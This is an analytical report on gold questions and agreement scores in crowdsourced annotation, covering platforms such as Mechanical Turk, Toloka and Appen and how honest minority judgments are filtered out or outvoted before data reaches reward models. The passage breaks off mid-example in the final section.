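# Agreement-based quality control in crowdsourced annotation and the pressure to conform

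## What annotators are asked, and why their answers are checked

Crowdsourced annotation means paying large numbers of people, most of them working online, to attach judgments to data. An annotator might mark whether a photograph shows a bird, whether a social media post is hateful, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use the results to train and test machine-learning systems. Buyers cannot watch the work being done, so they check the answers. They may compare an annotator's answers with a key prepared in advance or with other annotators' answers to the same items. Only the second method is called agreement-based quality control, but both reward annotators for giving the answer the buyer expects. This does no harm when that answer is correct. But when careful people differ on a question, annotators who lose money or access to work for disagreeing have a reason to give the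 answer they think others will give.

### How crowdwork runs

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which ran from 2005 to 2026, is the best-known crowdsourcing marketplace. A requester (the person or company that wanted the answers) posted a batch of small tasks with instructions, a price and a time limit. Workers accepted a task and submitted an answer, often for only a few cents. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the answer, and the worker earned the money only if the requester approved it.

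According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, a requester could reject work if they believed the worker had given a wrong answer, not completed the task correctly, or not followed the instructions. Amazon took no part in the decision. A worker who objected could write to the requester, though Amazon warned that some requesters did not read their messages every day. A rejected worker lost the payment for the task, and their approval rating, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters have accepted, went down. Requesters use this rating to decide who may take further work.

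For machine-learning data, requesters often pay for several answers to each item and combine them into one label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the common methods, which are a majority vote when there are two options and an average when annotators rate on a scale. The developer then treats the combined label as the truth about the item. The dataset that others later use may not include the individual answers.

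Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and announced in late August that it would shut the marketplace. According to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure, it closed permanently on 30 September, requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, and anything they left undecided was approved automatically. The closure also removed the Mechanical Turk workforce from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services for labelling and human review. Amazon gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

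The work has moved to other firms. TechRepublic lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies. Prolific recruits people for academic studies as well as for AI work, while AI laboratories tend to use vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI that employ vetted experts, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* adds Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and describes contractors (coders, lawyers, investment bankers, journalists) who write prompts for models and grade the responses. These people earn far more than a few cents per task, but their pay can still depend on conditions the client sets. One contractor told Bianet that her client cut the time allowed for each task and that assignments that took longer went unpaid.

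### From choices to a reward model

Much of the annotation that language-model developers buy consists of comparisons. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), for example, annotators see a question with two answers side by side, in random order, and choose which looks more like the work of a real user and, separately, which they would rather endorse. One of those answers came from a person, but in most preference collection both come from models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) writes the resulting record as (*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂, *Z*), where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, and *Z* is the annotator's choice. The developer uses a large set of these records to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer, and then uses its scores to train the language model toward responses that score well. *How Humans Help LLMs* tests the usual assumption that each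 choice is a random draw from the population, so that the probability *p*(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) of choosing the first response equals the share of people who prefer it. Under that assumption, if 70 people in 100 prefer the first response, the reward model ought to learn 0.7. Human choices are expensive, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers can use a language model to make the choices instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined people and models, and tested the combination against a set of choices that people had verified.

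### Why requesters check

Payment per task rewards speed, and some workers click without reading. Others run scripts. Amazon capped the number of tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to hinder automated submissions. Since chatbots became common, some workers have also pasted in answers from them.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how common pasting has become. In July and August 2025 they ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each, and recorded keystrokes and pasting. They flagged any participant who copied survey text and pasted in a passage of at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted to using a language model. This flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk, although everyone in both groups had an approval rating above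 98%. Xu and Malkin could not establish who had used a model, and a careless participant may have ticked the admission at random, so the figures measure only suspected use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate on Prolific. It analysed keystrokes from 928 participants over nearly the same months, and about 9% had submitted text that they had apparently not typed.

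Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer than people who use a chatbot to help them answer. A preprint reported that fewer than 1% of some 4,800 survey responses from twelve companies were flagged as machine-made, along with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's 2026 article *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific funded the work and has not released its detection tool to outside researchers, so nobody else can yet verify the numbers.

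All of these are surveys, and a labelling task is mostly clicks, with little text to paste. But Xu and Malkin found that the people they suspected of using a chatbot did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct, against 90.9%), even though current chatbots answer it easily. They guess that these participants pasted the written answers and clicked through the rest inattentively.

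Comparing annotators with one another is an easy way to catch that sort of clicking, because people who click at random rarely match anyone for long. Fleisig and colleagues say requesters collect several labels and measure inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same answer to the same item, because spam and inconsistency are prevalent. Comparison works less well against pasted answers. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, the suspected chatbot responses resembled one another more closely than the human ones did. If the same holds for labels, two workers who consult the same chatbot will look like two reliable workers. A careful annotator with an unusual opinion also fails the check. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from "noise".

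### Right answers, guidelines and opinions

How much a mismatch reveals about an annotator depends on the type of item. Some items have a correct answer. An annotator who marks a wrong sum as correct, for example, has made a mistake. Others require the annotator to apply written guidelines, such as a company's hate speech policy, even if the annotator thinks they are too strict or too lax. Still others call for the annotator's own view, such as whether a post feels hateful or which of two replies is more pleasant to read.

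Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the last two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Prescriptive annotation encodes one belief, which the guidelines spell out. It suits a moderation team that needs a model to apply its policy consistently. Descriptive annotation is more like a survey, because the dataset creator wants to capture the range of beliefs. They argue that dataset creators should choose one approach and state which they chose, because data collected without that choice neither captures the range of beliefs nor reliably encodes any one of them.

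Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines, 0.20 in the group reporting personal feelings, and 0.15 in the group with the short definition.

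The third group's result seems to me the more useful one for anybody who designs these tasks.

Annotators disagreed about as much when asked an objective-sounding question with a one-line definition as when simply asked how they felt, and they disagreed about much the same posts. A requester who gives so little guidance is collecting opinions, even if the instructions call them something else.

The three kinds of question also overlap in other ways. Guidelines never cover every case, so annotators sometimes have to use their own judgment. Careful people can disagree even on items that seem to have a correct answer. Fleisig and colleagues mention annotators who labeled images differently because an object's name varies by region, or because they disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". A single pair of chatbot responses can raise all three kinds of question if one response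 contains an arithmetic error, the other breaks a guideline, and the two differ in tone.

For items with a correct answer or adequate guidelines, the requester wants answers that conform to the facts or the guidelines. Agreement among annotators is useful evidence that they do, though a group can agree on a mistake. For items that ask for a personal view, pressure to conform distorts what the requester is trying to measure. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement scores on such items can at best show how subjective the task is, and do not measure annotator performance or dataset quality.

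### How a minority judgment disappears

In this report, an item is contested if careful annotators disagree on it because their judgments or values differ. An honest minority judgment is a careful, sincere answer that most other annotators do not share. Such an answer can fail to reach the finished dataset in three ways.

- **Removal.** The requester applies an agreement filter, a rule that removes, down-weights or refuses to pay annotators or answers that differ from the rest. Some language-model developers also screen annotators before the work begins.
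- **A changed answer.** The annotator stays, but gives a conforming report: the answer that he or she expects to match the others or to please the requester.
- **Outvoting.** The annotator answers sincerely, the requester keeps the answer, and the majority vote overrides it.

Changing an answer to match the majority is close to what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definition in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995): "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". Kuran had politics in mind. In his 1987 model, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises it, pressure to conform can sustain high declared support for a regime that most people privately oppose. The pressure on an annotator usually comes through pay and access to work, not from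 a crowd. A conforming report is a broader idea than preference falsification, because an annotator who guesses the majority's answer without forming a view has no private preference to falsify.

A simple example shows how alike the outcomes can look. Suppose that 70% of careful annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, that the requester wants each annotator's own view, and that five annotators, drawn at random, see each item. If all five answer honestly, the probability that A wins the vote is

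0.7⁵ + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 10(0.7³)(0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

Over 1,000 items with this split, annotators give 5,000 answers. About 1,500 of those answers are B, but B becomes the label on only about 163 items. Roughly two in three B answers are outvoted, compared with one in twelve A answers.

B can also lose share when the requester keeps individual answers instead of taking a majority vote. If half of the people who prefer B report A, B's share of the answers falls from 30% to 15%. If everyone is honest but an agreement filter removes 18 of the 30 B-preferring annotators in every hundred, 12 of the remaining 82 prefer B, which is again about 15%. A dataset in which B has 15% or 16% of the labels could therefore result from outvoting, changed answers or removed annotators, or from a pool in which only 15% of people preferred B to begin with. A reward model trained on any of these datasets would learn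 that about 85% of people prefer A, when the true figure in the first three cases is 70%. The losses also compound if the requester takes a majority vote of five after B's share has already fallen to 15%, because B then wins on fewer than 3% of items.

Better records would make it possible to tell some of these cases apart. If a dataset keeps every individual answer, anyone can recount the votes and see which answers were outvoted. A requester who also keeps rejected answers and the work of dismissed annotators can estimate what a filter removed, although annotators screened out at the start leave few answers to count. When annotators change their answers before submitting them, their original judgments can't be recovered because they were never recorded.

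## Gold-standard questions: checking answers against a key

A gold question is a task whose answer the requester fixed in advance. The requester mixes a few gold questions with the ordinary tasks, compares the annotator's answers with the key, and uses the share of matches to estimate the quality of the rest of the work. The estimate is unreliable when the key contains opinions, because a careful annotator can then fail the test by disagreeing with the requester.

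### Who writes the key and where the questions go

Usually the requester writes the key. At Appen, a data-annotation company, the author of a job creates its gold questions, and each contributor's answer is "checked against that of the job owner". Requesters can also delegate this work. Toloka's *Improve data labeling quality with automated control tasks* describes such a service on a crowdsourcing platform, in which algorithms picked suitable tasks from the requester's batch, experienced workers labelled them, and the tasks went back into the batch as gold.

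Other keys come from the annotators' own answers. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the documentation of an open-source annotation tool, describes an option that turns an ordinary item into a gold question once enough annotators have given it the same answer. The example settings require three annotators, all in agreement. The documentation recommends the option for finding "easy" items, but three people are too few to show that an item is easy. If 70% of careful annotators would answer A and 30% would answer B, the first three agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so more than a third of such items would enter the key. Potato does not grade those three on the item, but it grades later annotators on it and nearly always marks an honest answer of B wrong.

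Gold questions make up a small share of the work. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* (the platform's workers) advises requesters to make at least 1% of all tasks gold questions, and Toloka recommends 5–10% for small batches. Potato's example inserts one every 20 items. In Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, contributors answer some gold questions before they enter a job and more while they work.

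Annotators don't always find out which items were gold. On Appen, job designers write out the reason for each answer so that contributors learn from their mistakes. Appen also has a setting that hides both the answer and the fact that the item was a test, which helps when contributors share answers with one another. Potato hides the results from annotators by default, so that requesters can measure accuracy "without influencing annotator behavior".

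### Automatic scoring on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk had a built-in rule called ScoreMyKnownAnswers. According to Amazon's *Assignment Review Policies*, the requester supplied an answer key when creating the task, and the system scored each worker's answers as soon as they came in. The requester could set separate score thresholds for automatically approving the work, rejecting it, and offering the task to another worker. A requester who set no threshold for approval or rejection received the score and decided by hand.

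Under the strict scoring, an answer counted as a mismatch if it had the wrong case or different punctuation, or if the worker ticked only A when the key listed both A and B. Some low scores therefore came from formatting, and a requester who looked only at the percentage could not have told these from mistakes of judgment.

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases* gave the example of a requester who wanted workers to screen photos for inappropriate content. Each task held 20 photos. The requester knew the answers to 5 of them and wanted to use a worker's answers only if the worker got at least 4 of those 5 right. If the first worker fell short, Mechanical Turk offered the same 20 photos to a second worker and, if necessary, to a third, but no more. The settings in the example did not reject anyone, so the requester still had to decide whether to pay a worker who failed.

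In a second version of the example, three workers labeled every batch. Mechanical Turk automatically approved workers who correctly labeled 4 of the 5 photos with known answers. It excluded the other workers' answers when it calculated agreement on the 15 photos without known answers.

### The arithmetic of the pass mark

Suppose an annotator matches the key on each gold question with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of matching at least 4 of 5 is

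5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

An annotator who matches the key on 95% of items passes with probability 0.977, while someone who clicks at random between two options passes with probability 0.188. In these two cases the test works as the requester intends. But an equally careful annotator who matches the key on only 70% of items, because the gold photos are contested and they often see them differently from the requester, passes with probability 0.528. Over 20 such tasks, this annotator can expect to fail nine or ten times, whereas the first can expect to fail about once in 40 tasks.

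Most keys would contain both undisputed and contested questions. The table assumes that a careful annotator matches the key on 95% of the undisputed questions and 70% of the contested ones.

| Contested questions among the 5 | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.740 |
| 4 | 0.631 |
| 5 | 0.528 |

One contested question does little harm to a careful annotator, since the pass mark allows one miss. With two contested questions, the chance of failing rises from about 2% to 15%.

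The pass mark also changes who supplies the data. If 70% of annotators in a pool match the key 95% of the time, and the other 30%, who are equally careful, match it 70% of the time, the second group makes up only 19% of those who pass. Sending the failed tasks to new workers from the same pool does not restore that group's share.

These figures assume that answers are independent, so they understate the problem in one common case. If all five gold photos depend on the same question, such as whether swimwear counts as inappropriate, an annotator with a firm view will match the key on nearly all of them or nearly none. Almost all the annotators who disagree with the requester about swimwear would then fail, even though 70 per cent of answers might match the key overall.

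### Toloka's control tasks

Toloka kept a running record of each worker, whereas Mechanical Turk's rule scored one submission at a time. Toloka calls gold questions control tasks, and its 2023 documentation describes how a worker's percentage of correct answers became a "skill" score. Requesters could use the score to decide who saw their tasks, and the company suggested paying highly skilled workers more. Requesters could also set a rule that banned workers automatically.

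In one of Toloka's examples, a worker who had answered at least three control tasks and got fewer than 60% right lost access to the project. The rule counted up to ten of the worker's most recent control answers. After exactly three answers, a worker falls below 60% by matching the key at most once, which has a 0.7% chance of happening to the annotator who matches 95% of the time and a 21.6% chance for the one who matches 70% of the time. A harsher rule, in an example for programmers, banned anyone under 75% for ten days. Over ten answers, the first annotator has a 1.2% chance of falling below that line and the second a 62% chance, and the second risks falling below it again with every new control task.

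The platforms also treat a banned worker's earlier answers differently. Toloka kept them unless the requester rejected them or set a rule to have the tasks done again. Appen removes all of a contributor's judgments from the final output if their accuracy drops below the threshold, and replaces them with judgments from someone who stayed above it. An annotator at Appen who is marked wrong on a few disputed gold questions can therefore lose their answers to ordinary items, including answers that nobody had checked.

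Control tasks belong to Toloka's older crowd platform. In the company's current service, a language model checks every item after the requester has labelled a few sample tasks to show it what good work looks like. Clients pay only for work that passes. Toloka reports 89.1% accuracy at catching failures but does not explain on its product page how it measured this. The sample labels serve much the same purpose as an answer key. If they reflect the requester's taste, the checker may apply that taste to all of an annotator's answers, not only the few that a key would cover.

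### Selecting annotators and teaching them

Gold questions improve data by screening out people who do poorly and, when annotators see the correct answers, by teaching the rest what the requester wants. The teaching is often more valuable, especially when the guidelines make a distinction that annotators would not guess. For example, an annotator judging search results for "iphone" may not know whether a phone case counts as a match until they read an explanation.

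That example comes from *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested whether annotators also learn from gold questions which answer is usually right. They used product searches from a large online retailer, whose own experts had already judged the results. Mechanical Turk workers labeled each result "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". The researchers ran five versions of the task side by side, identical except for the gold questions. "Not Matching" was the correct answer to 8% of the gold questions in the first version and 84% in the last.

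Workers first had to complete 20 gold items and were paid only if they passed. After that, they saw five gold questions for every 20 ordinary items. When they made a mistake, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it, and workers with low accuracy were warned and then blocked. Of the 255 workers who came to the task, 149 did the training and 33 of those failed it.

The researchers scored workers in all five versions on the same set of results, 82.67% of which were "Not Matching". As the share of "Not Matching" in the gold questions rose from 8% to 84%, the share of "Not Matching" results that workers labelled correctly rose from 70.4% to 82.8%, and their average accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.0%. These accuracy figures depend heavily on the make-up of the test set, which the researchers had deliberately skewed toward "Not Matching" because earlier runs of the task had been mostly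 "Matching". A worker who clicked "Not Matching" every time would have scored higher than the average worker in any group. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.67%, in the version whose gold questions were split about equally between "Matching" and "Not Matching". They were 85% accurate when the gold questions had roughly the same skew as the test set.

Le and colleagues concluded that workers notice when one label dominates and then lean toward it, missing the exceptions. The trend is steady, but the groups were small (in each, between 17 and 37 workers passed the training) and the researchers report no significance tests. "Off Topic" answers also became rarer in the gold questions as "Not Matching" became more common, so the versions differed in more than one way. Toloka similarly advises spreading answers evenly across control tasks, because the requester may otherwise never see the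 errors workers make on a rare answer, and because an even spread discourages guessing.

The retailer's experts had a defensible answer for each search result. On contested items, annotators might pick up a key's leaning in the same way, but no expert answer would justify that leaning. If the longer reply wins in most of a requester's gold questions comparing chatbot replies, annotators who see the answers could learn to choose longer replies throughout the job, even when they prefer the shorter one.

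Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, measured how much feedback from gold questions improves work on a task that leaves little doubt about the right answer (*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*). They had Mechanical Turk workers draw boxes around every face in 140 photos, each containing 1 to 14 faces, and left out photos with cartoon characters or statues to avoid disputes over what counted as a face. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero, and the quality measure was the average score over all faces, as a percentage.

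Without gold questions, workers averaged 73.7. The researchers tried several other common remedies, including paying by the number of faces, paying a bonus afterwards, splitting photos into smaller jobs, and having workers build on one another's boxes. None beat that baseline, and most did significantly worse. Visible gold questions raised the average to 75.5. About one photo in five was a gold question, after which workers saw their own boxes next to the correct ones, along with the faces they had missed. A warning told them that poor results could bar them from future tasks. Replacing the warning with a bonus gave 74.7, which was not significantly different.

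Testing workers often at the start and less often later, with the same warning, gave 75.7. A revised version built on that schedule reached 79.3. It also showed workers a running accuracy score, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked workers who failed three gold questions in a row and had an average below the minimum. The team added these three features together, so it is unclear which produced the further gain. They suspect that clearly displaying scores and consequences mattered more than how often gold questions appeared.

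It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from teaching. Many workers in the visible-gold conditions left after a few tasks, which Hettiachchi and colleagues welcomed as a sign that the checks drove some workers away. If the weaker workers left, the average would have gone up even if nobody had learned anything. When the task is drawing boxes around faces, this hardly matters, because the requester gets better boxes either way. It matters more on contested items. An annotator with a minority view who leaves or fails takes that judgment out of the dataset, while one who stays and learns the requester's preferences may start submitting conforming reports. Visible gold can cause both losses, but hidden gold causes mainly the first, since annotators who never see the answers have little to learn from.

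One advantage of feedback is that annotators who disagree with the requester's answer can see it and object. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that annotators can't do this when gold questions are hidden. They recommend a button for reporting faulty gold questions, though their own interface did not include one.

### Gold questions that nobody disputes

Defenders of gold questions can say that all these problems come from bad keys. Toloka says that automatic checks of this kind apply only where a task has a single correct answer, and that a person needs to review creative or open-ended work. Its general advice is to keep ambiguous answers out of control tasks. A requester who follows that advice can still ask for opinions on every other item. In the photo example, if all five known photos are clear cases, a careful annotator with unusual views has the same 0.977 probability of passing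 as any other careful annotator, and answers to the other 15 photos don't affect the score.

The clearest case is a question that contains its own answer. One of Potato's sample attention checks asks annotators to select "Positive" to show they are reading carefully, so their opinion of the text can't affect the result. A few such questions can catch people who click without reading, even when the task is entirely about taste. Developers of preference datasets use similar tests.

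Undisputed gold is useful for identifying people who are not paying attention or did not understand the task, but it reveals little about how well they handle hard cases. For this reason, Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend that gold questions represent the whole dataset, including edge cases and ambiguous tasks. They also suggest that future systems might accept more than one correct answer. Their advice makes sense for tasks governed by guidelines, because annotators need the guidelines most in borderline cases, but not for tasks that ask for opinions.

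The defence also depends on what annotators believe about the scoring. If they know only that some items are hidden gold questions and that a low score ends the job, they have a reason to guess the requester's opinion on every item that might be scored. Requesters can remove that reason by telling annotators that only questions with clear answers are scored.

### When a key settles a question of taste

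The wording of the task is the first thing to check. If annotators must report what they feel or prefer, only they can supply the answer, so the only legitimate gold questions are tests of attention. A key is appropriate when they must judge whether something meets a rule, as long as the rule determines the answer.

A requester can test this by writing down the reason for each answer, as Appen asks authors to do. A reason that points to a fact or a sentence in the guidelines would persuade most careful people who had missed it. Potato's own examples include a clear case and a doubtful one. Few people would object to the key labeling a review negative when it calls a restaurant's service "absolutely terrible". Another review says the food was "okay but nothing special". The key labels it neutral on the grounds that the mixed signals balance out, but a reader could reasonably take the remark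 as mild disappointment and call it negative. Unless the guidelines say how to treat faint praise, the explanation only restates the key writer's reading.

Annotators' answers also provide evidence about whether the key is right. Toloka let requesters see the percentage of correct answers to each control task, and Potato reports which gold items annotators miss most. If 100 annotators each match the rest of the key 95% of the time, about 5 should miss any given question. If 30 miss one, either the key is wrong, the question is unusually hard, or careful people disagree about it. Low accuracy from the whole group is harder to interpret, because it could also come from inattention. Requesters should therefore look at the annotators who do well on the other gold questions. They should do this before banning anyone, because annotators banned early can't disagree with the key on later questions.

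Appen automatically pauses a job when too many contributors miss and contest its test questions. If the requester finds that the answers in the key were right, Appen suggests clearer instructions, better examples or a reworded question. These changes make sense when contributors have misunderstood a rule. On a question of taste, though, clearer instructions would raise scores by telling contributors which opinion to give. The requester should remove such a question from the key, use it as an ordinary task and keep every answer.

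## Agreement scores: checking annotators against one another

Most items in an annotation job have no answer key, but a requester who has bought several answers to each item can check annotators by comparing their answers. The comparison costs nothing extra and covers every item, whereas gold questions cover only a few. On matters of opinion, however, it treats the majority's answer as the correct one.

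### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same answer. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1. The table shows how many items received each pair of answers.

| | Owen answers 0 | Owen answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Meg answers 0** | 5 items | 3 items |
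| **Meg answers 1** | 1 item | 1 item |

They match on six items, so their percent agreement is 60%. Much of this could be luck. Meg answers 1 on 20% of the items and Owen on 40%. If they kept those proportions but scattered their answers at random, they would both answer 1 on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of items and both answer 0 on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, which makes 56% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, *A*ₒ, exceeds this expected agreement, *A*ₑ, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

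κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ) = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.09.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ, and it estimates chance from everyone's answers pooled together, not from each annotator's own habits. The general formula is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ. For two annotators and two possible answers it becomes

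α = 1 − (*n* − 1)*m* / (*n*₀*n*₁) = 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6) ≈ 0.095,

where *n* is the total number of answers (20), *m* is the number of items on which the annotators differ (4), and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of 0s and 1s (14 and 6). Alpha also works with more than two annotators, with missing answers, and with rating scales, on which a near miss can count for less than a large one. Both measures put Meg and Owen barely above chance.

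Correcting for chance can make kappa low even when annotators usually agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each mark 95% of posts harmless and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so their kappa is slightly below zero. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, use a similar case to argue that good data can have a low kappa. They also point out that a high kappa doesn't guarantee good data, since two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

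Low scores are common on subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. A requester who wants a higher score can write clearer guidelines or remove annotators who disagree. Röttger and colleagues got a kappa of 0.78 from annotators with detailed guidelines, without removing anyone for disagreeing. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the case in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, when they argue that high agreement scores require "eliminating divergent annotators or labels". But removing annotators is quicker than rewriting guidelines, and the score doesn't show which method a requester used.

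### From a dataset's score to a person's

Krippendorff presents alpha as a measure of how far a body of data can be trusted. A low value doesn't show whether any annotator is at fault, or which one. To score one annotator, a requester can average the kappas of all the pairs that include that person.

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, did this at IBM with short arguments on topics such as vegetarianism and flu vaccination. For each item, they hired 15 to 17 annotators through a crowdsourcing platform. The team calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators who had judged at least 50 of the same items. Anyone with at least five such pairs received a personal kappa, the average over those pairs. The team then averaged the personal kappas to get the kappa for the whole task.

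The researchers used the personal scores differently in two tasks. In the first, annotators read one argument, said whether it was for or against the topic, and then said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The researchers discarded annotators whose personal kappa on the for-or-against question was 0.35 or lower. That question usually has a right answer, so a careful annotator with unusual taste in arguments was unlikely to fail this check. The average kappa was 0.69 on that question and only 0.1 on the recommendations, but the researchers kept the recommendations, arguing that low agreement was inevitable on such a subjective question. They also discarded anyone who recommended at least 80% of the arguments, which would exclude people who clicked "yes" throughout but also those who liked most of the arguments.

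In the second task, annotators saw two arguments on the same side and chose the one that "most people" would prefer. The researchers discarded anyone with a personal kappa below 0.15 on the choice itself. The wording makes this filter easier to defend, because annotators were predicting other people's preferences, and someone who often missed the majority was predicting badly. But the answers shouldn't be treated as the annotators' own preferences.

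Other steps in the second task also favoured agreement. Some of the gold questions were pairs on which at least 90% of annotators had already agreed, and annotators who failed 30% or more of the gold questions were removed. For training models, the researchers kept only pairs on which at least 70% of the remaining annotators chose the same winner, which cut 14,000 pairs to 9,100. The average kappa of 0.42 describes the annotators who passed. When the researchers had 500 pairs judged again a few months later, the share of annotators choosing each argument correlated at 0.81 with the share in the first round. This is good evidence that the filtered crowd's judgment was stable, but it can't show whether the discarded annotators held an equally stable minority view, because the second round used the same filter.

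### SimplePlurality on Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk could score workers against one another, and approve or reject them, without the requester reading a single answer. The policy that did this was called SimplePlurality, and Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* describes how it worked. (HIT, for Human Intelligence Task, was Amazon's name for a task.)

When creating a task, the requester listed the questions to compare and set a threshold for agreement. Once the task was ready for review, Mechanical Turk calculated, for each question, the percentage of workers who had given the most popular answer. If that percentage was above the threshold, the most popular answer became the agreed answer. Each worker's score was the percentage of questions on which they had given the agreed answer, counting only questions that had one.

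| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Agreed answer | Workers who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat | 66% |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue | 66% |
| C | large | large | large | large | 100% |
| D | Furry | fur | furr | none | – |
| **Worker's score** | **100%** | **66%** | **66%** | | |

Workers 2 and 3 each differed from the others on one of the three questions that counted. If the garment was a thick cardigan, Worker 2's "sweater" may have been the better answer.

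As with gold questions, the requester could set score thresholds for automatic approval and rejection. With the rejection threshold at 70, Worker 2 and Worker 3 would each have lost their pay for the whole task and had their approval rating lowered over a single word. They would also have received the same explanation, since the requester wrote the reason for automatic rejections in advance.

On question D, the three workers had apparently noticed the same thing but written it in three different ways, and dropping the question kept them from being penalized for spelling. Depending on the threshold, the same rule can also protect annotators who disagree about substance. Amazon Mechanical Turk's own examples set the threshold at 100, evidently to require a unanimous answer, although the rule as written required a score above the threshold, which would be impossible. If only unanimous questions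 count, every worker who answered them scores 100%, so nobody can fail for dissenting.

The requester then loses items. Suppose three workers answer each question and 70% of careful annotators would choose A. As in the Potato example, all three agree only 37% of the time, so 63% of such questions get no agreed answer. On questions with two possible answers where each worker is right 95% of the time, only about 14% get no agreed answer. A requester who keeps only the agreed answers therefore loses most of the contested items, and about 93% of the contested items that remain are labeled A.

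In Amazon's remaining example, two workers sorted a product into a category. If they disagreed, Mechanical Turk offered the task to a third worker and allowed an extra hour for it. The workers also tagged the product and could leave comments, but the requester compared only the categories. Free text would have failed the comparison too often, as question D did.

### Toloka's majority vote

Toloka also had a majority-vote rule that pooled a worker's answers across tasks, described in its *Majority vote* (last updated in July 2023). (Toloka has since introduced a new self-serve platform, announced in *Expert human data is now available to all*.) The requester chose how many workers would do each task and how many matching answers made a majority, for example three out of five. Toloka treated the majority's answer as "indirect confirmation" of the correct one. The rule ignored control tasks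 and used only ordinary items, for which nobody had prepared an answer.

Once enough workers had finished a task, Toloka counted answers that matched the majority as correct and all others as incorrect. As with control tasks, the percentage correct became the worker's skill score. In the sample settings, which used up to ten of a worker's responses, anyone with at least three responses and a score below 65% lost access to the project. Only the requester could see the reason for a ban, so a worker banned for honestly disagreeing with the majority might not have learned why.

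Requesters could also refuse payment. Toloka's (2023) developer reference includes a rule that rejects all of a worker's submissions if the worker has given at least ten responses and fewer than 60% of them match the majority. The sample message to the worker is "Too low quality".

Toloka advised requesters not to use majority vote for tasks without a correct answer, such as "Which image do you like best?" It also ruled out transcription, selecting objects in a photo, and questions with many possible answers, because even good workers would rarely match exactly. In one example, workers had to pick at least three of twenty categories for an image or report that it had not loaded. Workers who looked properly would pick different combinations and produce no majority, so most of the tasks that counted would be ones where everyone, including workers who had only clicked through, had reported a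 missing image.

This is sound advice, and a requester who followed it would not ban people for their taste in pictures. But many opinion questions seem to have a correct answer. Röttger and colleagues found that when annotators are asked "Is this post hate speech?", they give their own opinions unless they also get detailed guidelines. A requester asking such a question could read Toloka's warning, decide that it didn't apply, and turn on the rule.

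### A case in which honest annotators fail

Suppose 60% of the items in a job are contested. On these, the same 70% of annotators always answer A and the other 30% always answer B, all sincerely. On the uncontested items, each annotator matches the majority 95% of the time. Five annotators drawn at random answer each item, and three matching answers make a majority.

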